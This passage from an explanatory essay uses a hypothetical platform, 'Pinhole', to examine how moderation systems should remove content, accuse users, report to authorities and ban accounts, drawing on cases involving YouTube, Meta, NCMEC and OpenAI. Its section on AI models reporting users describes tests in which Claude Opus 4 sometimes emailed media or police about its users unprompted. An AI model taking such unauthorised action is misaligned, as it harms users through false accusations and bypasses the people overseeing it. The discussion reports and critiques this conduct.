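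It's less clear whether distrusting the AI helps. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Scepticism helped much less in a University of Washington hiring experiment, in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). When the simulated AI favoured one racial group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

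*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found a milder effect, with automation bias in its purest form appearing in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this bias more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to show a difference. But time pressure did seem to make people follow the wrong advice more closely.

Fewer studies examine moderation itself. *Power Echoes* (2026) compared people who moderated disputes between unequal parties with and without AI help, and found that the help reduced some of their biases and increased others. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, examined ten real comments from AOL's comment sections that both an AI system and a paid moderator had assessed. The two disagreed on four of the ten, so the moderators weren't simply copying the software. In three of those four cases, most of the users surveyed sided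 with the AI, so the moderators weren't necessarily right. The ten comments were hand-picked, so 40% isn't an estimate of the usual rate of disagreement.

A platform can't use a published experiment to estimate how strong automation bias is among its own reviewers. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* points out that laboratory participants usually have little at stake, which may make them more willing to agree with the machine. Real reviewers have more at stake, but they also have quotas and hundreds of similar cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A platform can change at least the interface and accountability.

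### Hiding the score

One obvious change is to hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has recorded her own judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

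However, people don't like having to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this requirement reduced people's reliance on the AI, but they preferred and trusted the designs without it. A reviewer in a hurry may click any answer just to reveal the AI's score. The platform can discourage this by treating the first answer as her decision and requiring a reason if she changes it.

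The order of the queue can also reveal the score. If the highest-scoring cases always come first, reviewers soon learn that the morning's cases are mostly violations. Shuffling the cases within each hour's batch would hide the ranking without delaying the urgent ones much.

The score becomes useful again once the reviewer has decided. *Supporting Human Raters* suggests using a language model to pick out decisions that need another human rating. The gun service could similarly send confirmed flags with low scores to a second reviewer. Of its 1,095 daily flags, 915 score between 0.80 and 0.90, and only 15 of those are true. A careful reviewer would confirm about 14 of the true ones and 45 of the false ones. Reviewing those 59 cases again would take three hours a day and spare about 43 innocent users, but it would miss roughly one more gun seller. It would catch most of the mistakes that a second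 review of every confirmed case would catch, in less than half the time.

Explanations, such as highlighting the part of the photograph that raised the score, are a less reliable aid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that such explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A platform that wants to show them should do so after the first judgement too.

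### Preselected answers and written reasons

The review screen should start with neither answer selected. A preselected answer saves time if it's usually correct, but most flags in the gun queue are wrong, so saving time is a poor reason to preselect "violation" there. Preselecting "no violation" would save more clicks, but a tired reviewer could then let every gun seller through by accepting the default.

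Writing a reason for each decision slows reviewers down and makes them connect the evidence to the rule. A reason as short as "Photograph shows a handgun, caption gives a price" is enough. A reviewer who can't write such a sentence probably shouldn't confirm the flag. The written reason also helps whoever hears the appeal.

But a platform has to be careful about which decision needs the extra work. Beck and colleagues divided their participants into two groups. Both had to say when the AI's figure was wrong, but one group also had to enter the right one. That group corrected fewer figures and let more of the AI's errors through. It also rejected fewer of the AI's correct figures, so its overall accuracy didn't fall. In a review queue, letting more of the AI's errors through would mean banning more innocent users, while rejecting fewer of its correct answers would mean catching more gun sellers.

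Reviewers will tend to clear too few cases if only clearing takes extra work. Pinhole requires a written reason for clearing a case, so it should require one at least as long for confirming a flag. On the gun queue, half a minute of writing per case would add about nine hours a day. Pinhole could instead let reviewers clear a case by choosing a reason from a short list, and require a written sentence only when they confirm a flag. That would add little more than an hour a day, though some reviewers might then clear cases to avoid writing.

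Paying reviewers for accuracy can't replace good design. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a chance of a bonus, but it made no meaningful difference, possibly because it was small. Trying harder also won't help a reviewer who doesn't know whether the rule covers antique pistols. Participants caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the task's rules, compared with 82% of spelling mistakes.

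### A second reviewer for permanent bans

The estimate of about three wrongful bans a day after a second review depends on the two reviewers making mistakes independently of each other. But both can misjudge the same case, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon.

Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 false flags are easy, such as photographs of hairdryers, and reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of them. The other 50 show realistic replica guns with prices, and reviewers wrongly confirm 80% of those. One reviewer would still disable the accounts of about 50 innocent users, 40 of whom sell replicas. But a second reviewer with the same knowledge would again confirm 80% of those 40, so 32 innocent users would lose their accounts, instead of the three expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. The service would do better to explain replicas in the rule, or to send these cases to someone who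 can recognise replicas.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. A second reviewer who reads "confirmed by Daniel Osei" is likely to agree with Osei. The software should show her the same evidence he saw, without his answer or his reason, and shouldn't tell her that he reviewed the case first. If she receives only cases he confirmed, she'll soon work out that he confirmed them all. Adding some cases he cleared would prevent this and would also uncover some of the gun sellers he missed.

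If the two reviewers disagree about a permanent ban, the simplest rule is that the ban doesn't happen. The platform can still remove the post or suspend the account for a week. A third reviewer could break the tie, but that would weaken the protection, because the platform would then need only two votes out of three.

One reviewer and a quick appeal may be enough for a seven-day suspension. A second review makes the most sense for permanent bans, which do more damage and are less common.

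### Specialists in language and law

An average error rate can hide a much higher one for some users. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 false flags concern posts in Swahili, and that reviewers who can't read them confirm 40% instead of the usual 5%. Reviewers would then wrongly disable the accounts of 40 Swahili speakers and 45 other users. Swahili speakers would make up a tenth of the users wrongly flagged but nearly half of those wrongly disabled.

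Better software may not make up for a shortage of reviewers who speak a language. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors and inconsistencies in the labelled examples for Swahili and Maghrebi Arabic. The report attributed these partly to how few speakers companies hire to label content. If the same companies also lack reviewers who speak these languages, nobody can notice the classifier's mistakes.

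An ordinary reviewer can apply a platform's own rule against all gun sales without a lawyer. If the rule bans only illegal sales, the answer may depend on the country, the seller's licence and the age of the weapon, and she should be able to pass the case to a lawyer. Some harms also call for separate teams. According to Microsoft's *Reviewer training*, the company gives specialised teams extra training for severe harms such as child sexual exploitation.

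Specialists are expensive and often busy, so their cases wait longer. Pinhole can hold the flagged photograph in the meantime, but it shouldn't let a reviewer who can't read the caption decide just because she is available.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green thinks that requiring human review can itself do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They accept an algorithm's wrong advice, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse.

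Green's next argument matters more for platforms. Because the policies assume that oversight works, they make it acceptable to use tools that would otherwise be too unreliable, and they shift blame from the managers who chose the tool to the front-line worker who followed it. In one of his examples, the 2016 case *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the court was worried about errors and biases in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It still allowed judges to use the program in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. Green objects that the court had no good reason to expect judges to correct the program's mistakes.

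A later experiment supports him. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, and they were no more likely to reject it when the AI discriminated.

The argument would apply to a platform that used the gun classifier. Few people would defend letting the classifier ban users on its own. Adding reviewers lets the service say that a person approves every ban. But if those reviewers defer to the classifier, 300 innocent people still lose their accounts each day, and they have more trouble convincing anyone that the ban was a mistake.

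Whether this poor review is better than none depends on what the service would do without it. If the service would ban everyone the classifier flags, the reviewers save 700 innocent people a day from being banned. If it would never have used the classifier for bans, the promise of review has led to 300 wrongful bans a day. Green has the second possibility in mind.

One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than he suggests. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts much of the criticism but tries to work out when oversight succeeds. Its conditions are that the overseer can change the outcome and has access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and intentions that suit the role. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case doesn't have time to consult the facts, and one with an agreement target has a reason to aim for agreement instead of the right decision. Pinhole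 could fix both problems.

Green argues that if people must keep overriding an algorithm, its owner should improve it or stop using it. This is good advice for a program that recommends decisions, but a program that only flags can be useful even when it is usually wrong. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on a representative sample of tweets from one day in 2022. None could find most of the hate speech without also flagging many acceptable tweets. Yet about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, so reviewers could use the scores to decide where to look. Tonneau and colleagues recommend leaving the decisions to people, with several independent reviews to reduce mistakes.

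That reply works only if reviewers treat the flag as a reason to examine the case, and Green would want proof that they do. He would keep human oversight, but a government agency would have to publish evidence that both the tool and the planned oversight work, and win public approval, before using them. A private platform has no electorate, but it could test its reviewers on old cases and publish their error rates before letting a new classifier's flags lead to bans. A platform that can't show that its reviewers reject bad flags shouldn't advertise their approval as a safeguard.

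### When reviewers run short

Suppose three of the gun service's nine reviewers leave. The remaining six together have 36 hours a day for casework, enough for 720 cases, so 375 go unreviewed each day. In less than four days, the wait passes 48 hours, the longest hold Pinhole allows. After a month, the backlog is more than 11,000 cases.

The most dangerous response to a staff shortage is to automatically disable any account whose case nobody has opened within two days. If reviewers take cases in random order, about 342 of the 375 unreviewed cases each day concern innocent users. The shortage would then cause nearly seven times as many wrongful bans as careful reviewers do. This policy needs only one timer setting, and a manager may describe it as a way to avoid delays. The timer should instead lift the hold on the account and leave the case in the queue. About 33 gun sellers a day would then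 stay active for longer, or fewer if reviewers took the highest-scoring cases first.

A typical batch of 50 flags contains about 46 innocent users and four gun sellers, so one click on "approve all" would disable the accounts of about 46 innocent users. Clicking "clear all" would wrongly clear only the four sellers. The software can reasonably allow bulk clearing but require reviewers to approve bans one at a time, though the exception for batches of spam accounts can still apply.

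Some platforms act automatically and have staff check a sample of the actions. This can work for removals that carry no penalty, which are easy to reverse, but it can't replace human approval of bans, because it does nothing for innocent users outside the sample.

A better option for the gun service is to raise its threshold. At 0.90 the classifier produces 80 true flags and 100 false ones. Careful reviewers could check all 180 in nine hours and would disable 76 gun sellers and five innocent users. Keeping the threshold at 0.80 would catch about 14 more sellers, but it would take another 46 hours of review a day and disable 45 more innocent users. The real gain from raising the threshold would be somewhat smaller, because high-scoring false flags probably look more like guns and would fool reviewers more often. Even so, a service with too few reviewers should send them fewer, more accurate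 flags before it asks them to work faster.

For harms such as hate speech, fewer flags also mean that more people see the material. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue in which moderators reviewed the most hateful and popular tweets first. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, they would have prevented an average of only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across six languages. Moderation gave meaningful protection in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. In the simulation, preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, which suggests that the company could afford to do better.

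### YouTube in spring 2020

In early 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. Before then, reviewers had cleared millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what its remaining staff could check or let the software remove more videos unchecked. It chose the second option and acknowledged that some harmless videos would be removed too.

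YouTube removed just over 11.4 million videos from April to June, about twice as many as in the previous quarter (The Jakarta Post, *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules*, 2020). Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where the company deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, accounting for 33.5% of the total (MyJoyOnline, 2020).

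YouTube also limited the consequences of removals that no person had checked. It generally didn't issue a strike unless a person had reviewed the video, except when it had very high confidence in the software. Pinhole follows the same rule without that exception. Under YouTube's rule, most software mistakes took down a video without bringing the uploader closer to losing their channel.

Appeals to YouTube rose from about 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube had expected the increase and assigned extra staff to handle appeals. It reversed half of the appealed removals, up from 25% in the previous quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube restored 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before.

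The 161,000 restored videos were 1.4% of those removed, but this figure doesn't measure the software's error rate, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. The 50% success rate of appeals doesn't apply to the other removals either, since people with good cases may have been more likely to appeal. YouTube therefore couldn't tell from its appeals how many harmless videos stayed down. The decision to withhold strikes helped the owners of those videos more than the right of appeal did, because it protected them whether or not they appealed.

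## Accusing: what the user and the authorities are told

A platform can withhold a strike, as YouTube did in 2020, and still accuse the uploader by telling her in the removal notice that she broke a particular rule. It may also send the accusation to an outside body, such as the police or a child-protection organisation. Pinhole requires a separate approval for each.

### How a category becomes a charge

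Suppose a Pinhole member uploads a photograph of her young son in a paddling pool. The classifier returns "child nudity, 0.93" and queues the photograph for review. A reviewer sees that it does show a naked child and removes it. Months earlier, an engineer had linked the "child nudity" category to section 4 of Pinhole's rules, titled "Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity". The notice service copies that title into a template, and the mother reads that she has violated Pinhole's rules on child sexual exploitation.

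The accusation that she had exploited someone came from the title of a rule, not from the classifier's output or the reviewer's conclusions. Whoever wrote the title was probably thinking about how to organise a long document.

Pinhole can prevent this by giving nudity and exploitation separate rules. It should also show the reviewer the exact sentence that the member will read, and store that sentence in the approval record. The notice service would then send only that sentence.

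### What Meta told its users

Meta has a rule with a similarly broad title, covering child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. In 2025 more than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans they considered mistaken, often under this rule. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old Texan, whom it calls Lucia, who lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta didn't tell her which post had caused the ban, so she could only guess that its software had mistaken her and a friend, also 21, for children in a photograph showing them in bikini tops. Meta restored the account, without explanation, about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

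A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case and decided he had broken the rule. Instagram later restored the account and apologised, telling him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, the company banned him again. He was afraid the police would come to his door.

Similar complaints continued in 2026. In March, CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* described a young woman who posted pictures of her dogs. Meta told her family "We got this wrong" only after the television station intervened. A high-school student who posted her artwork was still locked out, and Meta had told her she couldn't request another review. That summer, Meta rejected an appeal from Jack Rastorfer, a 19-year-old who films sports events and finds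 most of his clients through Instagram. It admitted its mistake after a television station reached someone at the company, according to PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta*.

These cases show that Meta has accused innocent people of something very serious, and that at least one human check failed to correct the mistake. They don't show how often this happens, because people who believe they are innocent are more likely to call a reporter, and reporters choose the most convincing cases. A petition against the bans had more than 64,000 signatures by spring 2026, but that doesn't establish how many bans were mistaken.

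The error rate can't be calculated from Meta's own figures either. The Indianapolis station WRTV found that Meta acted on 9.9 million pieces of content for child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, up from 4.6 million in the first quarter. More abuse, better detection or more mistakes could each explain the rise. Meta made about 9,900 mistakes in three months if 0.1% of those actions were wrong, and 198,000 if 2% were. A few hundred complaints to a broadcaster are consistent with either number.

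Meta told WRTV that it is working to improve enforcement and that people can appeal. In 2025 it had acknowledged wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Meta could settle much of the argument by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of these bans and publishing the results.

### Choosing the words

A notice should claim no more than the platform knows when it sends it. Pinhole might use four wordings:

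| Wording | What Pinhole must know first | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "We have held this photograph for review until 6 p.m. on Thursday." | Software or a person has flagged it | Whether it breaks a rule |
| "This photograph matched a file on our list of banned images." | The software found a match | Whether the match and the list are right |
| "A reviewer removed this photograph because it shows nudity." | A reviewer has looked at it | Who posted it, and why |
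| "You violated our rule against sexual images of children." | A reviewer has examined the photograph, the account and the context | Whether an appeal will succeed |

"Held for review" is the safest of these as long as somebody reviews the photograph by Thursday. If the queue is three weeks long, the notice is false. The wording is also too vague to serve as the statement of reasons the Digital Services Act requires. Pinhole could add that its software flagged the photograph as possible nudity and that nobody has checked it yet.

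Whether "matched a known file" sounds neutral depends on the file. A member told that her holiday picture matched a known child abuse image will feel accused, and similarity matching can flag a picture that isn't the known image. Even an exact match can mislead if the list is wrong, as with the Colombian police cartoon. Telling people about matches also helps offenders, who can alter an illegal image and upload it repeatedly until the notices stop. For child abuse images, Pinhole therefore tells the member that it has held a file for a safety review, without mentioning a match.

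The words "you violated" add a claim about the person. If a thief posted the image from a stolen account, the account's owner hasn't violated anything. Pinhole should use these words only after a reviewer has checked the sign-in history, and many cases don't need them. Pinhole can tell a member who posts a photograph of a banned knife that it removed the photograph, and why, without accusing her of a violation.

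However the notice is worded, the user needs to know which post it refers to. Lucia couldn't explain a photograph that Meta had not identified. Pinhole can't send a member the suspected child abuse image, but it can give the date and time of the upload and the country of the sign-in. A member who was asleep in Leeds when a phone in another country uploaded the file could then use those details in an appeal.

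### Labels on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, separates describing an account from removing it. It runs on the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets different organisations handle hosting, apps and moderation. Anyone can set up a labelling service, which publishes short, signed statements about posts or accounts, such as "spam" or "graphic media".

Each label identifies the service that issued it and the post or account it describes. A label can apply to only one version of a post and can have an expiry date. To withdraw a label, the service publishes a second label that cancels the first. Users choose which services to subscribe to, and for most labels they can set the app to ignore the label, show a warning or hide the post.

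An independent labelling service can't delete anything. Only whoever runs the server that stores an account, or the app that displays it, can take it down. If a service wrongly labels a florist as a spammer, people who don't subscribe to that service see her posts as before.

The separation is weaker when an app applies a service's labels to all its users. Bluesky's official app does this with the company's own moderation labels, which can therefore have nearly the same effect as a removal. If another popular app hid every account that a certain service labels as spam, that service would control who appears in the app. Labels are also public, so labelling the florist a "scammer" accuses her in front of her customers, whereas a private notice would have reached only her. A labelling service should therefore prefer terms that describe a post, such as "unverified prize offer", to terms that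 accuse its author.

### The American duty to report

Federal law makes some accusations compulsory. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, American companies that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to NCMEC, the clearinghouse to which Apple also planned to send its reports. Since 2024 the duty has also covered the enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Companies don't have to search for any of this, but a company that knows of it and deliberately fails to report it can be fined, up to $1 million for repeated failures by the largest providers.

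The company's report to NCMEC contains the file, if there is one, and whatever account information the company chooses to include. NCMEC's staff and software check for signs that a child is in immediate danger and try to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC then makes the report available to a police force there, often an American Internet Crimes Against Children task force. In 2025 about 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, so a Californian company's report may go to police in the Philippines or Britain.

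NCMEC received 21.3 million reports that year, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports from online services. NCMEC treated about 53,000, or one in 400, as urgent. It sorts reports into "referrals", which usually give police enough information to act on, and "informational" reports, which either contain too little information or include an image that people have already reported many times. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, which add up to more than 21.3 million, so it seems to have counted some reports twice.

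NCMEC is stricter about its list of known images. Its analysts review a file at least three times before sharing its hash with companies, whereas Meta required two reviewers for the bank that held the Colombian cartoon. The extra care makes sense because one wrong hash could lead to reports about many people.

### When no employee has opened the file

A company can send a report without anyone there having looked at the file. In 2015 Google's software found that four images attached to an email in Luke Wilson's account matched images that Google employees had judged to be child abuse. Google reported him automatically, and NCMEC passed the report to a task force in San Diego. An agent there opened the four files without a warrant and described them in his applications for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home.

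The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already searched something, the police may usually repeat that search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided whether a government agent's search had gone further than Google's.

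No Google employee had opened Wilson's files, so the agent was the first person in the investigation to see them, and he learned details that Google's report didn't contain. The court therefore ruled that he should have obtained a warrant, and it overturned the conviction. A California appeals court had already accepted the same search in a separate state prosecution of Wilson.

By contrast, the Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth, in *United States v. Miller* (2020), accepted similar searches. They reasoned that a hash match makes the file's contents almost certain, so an officer who opens it only confirms what the company already knew. The Second Circuit came closer to the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024). It held that a match did not justify opening the file without a warrant, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in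 good faith.

In federal cases, police in California or New York therefore need a warrant to open a file that no employee has viewed, while police in Texas or Ohio generally don't. This will remain so unless the Supreme Court settles the disagreement. A warrant is seldom hard to get, because a match with a known image is strong evidence. But getting one takes time, and a task force with thousands of reports may put aside those with files no employee has viewed.

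Pinhole's child-safety officers open each file before they approve a report, and the report names the officer and the time. This gives police a firmer basis for opening the file, and it catches false matches before an innocent person is investigated. The drawback is that staff have to view the images, which would be terrible work. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025. At 30 seconds each, viewing them all once would take 245,000 hours, or about 160 people working full-time for a year. The industry could afford that many people. Fewer than half the images were unique, so companies could reduce the work by having staff view each unique image once and using software to recognise exact copies. Under *Wilson*, however, police would still need a warrant to open the copies.

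### The "junk" tips

Meta sent about 13.8 million, or two-thirds, of the 20.5 million reports that NCMEC received in 2024. New Mexico has sued the company, accusing it of failing to protect children from exploitation. In February 2026, investigators testified in the case that many of Meta's tips were "junk".

*New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports testimony from Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's Exploited Children Division, that Meta kept reporting viral images and memes. When someone had hacked an account, Meta's report was linked only to the original owner, so investigators reached a dead end. McNulty had written to Meta in 2023 warning that its reports lacked credibility with the police. At one point, about two-thirds of the task forces declined to accept its tips.

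The hacked accounts show how an accurate flag can still produce a false accusation. The software may have been right to flag the image as illegal, but the report connected it to a woman who had nothing to do with it, and police could have spent weeks investigating her.

Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified in March that federal reporting requirements were the reason for the company's excess of potentially useless tips (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). His explanation is plausible as far as volume is concerned, because a company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so its lawyers will usually tell it to send the doubtful cases.

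McNulty told the court that companies must report but can choose what to include, so the law was not the reason the reports contained so little. Meta could have marked an image as a widely shared meme, or added that the account showed signs of a break-in. McNulty also said the reports had improved over the previous two years or so.

Other companies have sent reports that accuse nobody. Amazon AI Services found suspected abuse images in data for training AI systems and sent NCMEC more than a million reports in 2025. None included a location or a suspect, according to The Washington Times (2026), and NCMEC told a senator that police could not act on any of them. Amazon's reports have since improved significantly, according to NCMEC.

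Pinhole can avoid most of these problems by requiring each report to state what the file shows, who viewed it, what connects it to the account owner, and any reason to doubt that connection. If Pinhole later clears the member, it should send NCMEC a correction under the same case number. The correction won't undo the first report, but an officer who opens the file a year later will see both.

### Europe's rule on human confirmation

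Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exception to the EU's rules on confidential communications, allowed messaging and email services to scan for child sexual abuse on several conditions. One was that a person had to confirm any suspected grooming, or any suspected abuse image that was not already known, before the company reported it. The company could report matches with known images without that check.

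The regulation expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, couldn't agree in time to extend it. When a similar gap first arose in December 2020, NCMEC's reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Although some of the lost reports would have been worthless, others would have led investigators to abused children.

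In July the EU agreed on a replacement, which is due to last until April 2028 while negotiations on permanent rules continue. Parliament wanted to keep human confirmation for material that nobody had previously identified (The Korea Times, *EU Parliament backs extension of chat monitoring to detect child abuse*, 2026). It also excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council accepted Parliament's amendments on 23 July (Council of the EU, *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26*, 2026), so the human confirmation requirement should have carried over into the new law.

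The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) contains the text that Parliament approved. The text's introductory paragraphs call for a complaints procedure, particularly for people whose lawful content a company has removed or reported. They also call for companies to correct errors without delay. These provisions matter most for reports that software sends on its own.

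The EU's distinction between known and new images reflects the strength of the evidence quite well. A person has already judged an image that matches a verified hash, but no one has judged a new image that only a classifier has scored. Under the European approach, Google could have reported Wilson's four files without opening them, but it would have needed a person to confirm a new photograph of a child in a bath before reporting it.

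### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

A platform can also err by telling the police too little. On 10 February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suspect, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

OpenAI set out its version in a letter to the Canadian government. Its software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They found a violation and OpenAI closed the account, but the company saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account despite the ban.

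OpenAI had the power to refer the case to the police. US law requires companies to report child abuse material but imposes no similar general duty to report threats of violence. It is disputed who inside the company made the decision. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leadership refused. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral and decided against it, according to CP24 (2026).

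Nobody can know whether one telephone call could have prevented the attack, though British Columbia also claims it could have. The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* reports that the police already knew of her mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have changed how they saw her, or it might only have added to the information they already had. The public can't judge how clear the warning signs were, because OpenAI has not released the conversations.

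OpenAI was right to decide on the ban and the referral separately. But separation of duties mainly protects people from wrongful action. If every referral needs approval, a single mistaken refusal can stop one, and nobody outside the company will notice.

For threats to life, Pinhole could let a reviewer who disagrees with a refusal take the case to a second approver. It could also require a written reason for each refusal and reopen the case if the banned person returns. A second approver would lead to more mistaken referrals, since each doubtful case would get two chances of approval. That seems acceptable when lives may be at risk, but not for a stolen photograph.

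### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI had begun some of the changes before the letter, bringing in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to revise its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

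The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its software. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he hadn't yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. The government also asked OpenAI to look again at accounts it had flagged.

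In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter. The total alone can't show whether the new criteria work, because the referrals could include several people about to attack somebody or could all concern people writing fiction. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on referrals in early 2027. The report would be most useful if it gave the number of cases that reviewers declined to refer and what the police found in the cases they received.

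Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter approach to flag more innocent users. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he compares it with automatic reports that wrongly implicated parents over bath-time photographs. As with the gun classifier, most of the warnings could be wrong even if the system is very accurate. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. If the company refers 40 of the 50 and wrongly refers one in a million of the others, police will receive 40 justified warnings and 500 mistaken ones. A police force might still want all 540, but it should treat them as reasons for careful inquiry, not for an armed raid.

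OpenAI is also adding milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. If nobody reviews the case during the pause, software alone has briefly suspended the user. Since July, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, and it is working on similar notices for pauses. A parent may take such a message very seriously, so it needs the same careful wording as a notice to the user.

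### Whether an AI model may report its user

At OpenAI, software flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and people decided whether to call the police. A chatbot that can send email could in principle contact the police without a person making that decision.

Two leading developers have published rules against AI models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to rule out such reports, at least for now. Anthropic accepts that a report could be justified in principle, after the model had tried everything else. But it thinks that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, took a similar position. They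 barred models from appointing themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

These rules restrict the models but leave the companies free to make reports. Both companies can still scan conversations, have staff review them and contact the police.

Giving the model more freedom to report crimes could help victims, because the only evidence may be in its conversations and a human review could take hours that a victim doesn't have. But the model has only the information it is given, and it can't ring the bank or interview the people involved. A user who wants to harm a colleague could upload forged invoices and ask for help with the accounts, hoping that the model will report the colleague for fraud. At the scale of a popular chatbot, even rare mistakes would produce many false accusations.

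A written instruction may not be enough to prevent such reports. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes emailed the media or law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing by its users. The testers had given it the necessary tools and encouraged it to act boldly, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Because of this risk, Pinhole's AI agent can only draft reports and has no email account.

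## Disabling accounts, hearing appeals and restoring access

Few people who break a platform's rules are reported to the police. For most, the worst the platform can do is close their account, and it has several milder options.

### Choosing the measure

Pinhole uses four measures:

| Measure | Example | Who has to agree | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | No uploads while somebody checks a photograph | Nobody, for the first 48 hours | It expires, or a reviewer clears the case |
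| Feature restriction | No comments for 14 days | One reviewer | On a fixed date, or on appeal |
| Timed suspension | No access for 7 days | One reviewer | On a fixed date, or on appeal |
| Permanent ban | No access | Two reviewers, after the member has had a chance to reply | Only on appeal |

A feature restriction and a hold can look the same to a member, since either might stop her from uploading, but the restriction is a penalty for something a reviewer has already found. Pinhole requires more agreement for measures that are harder to undo.

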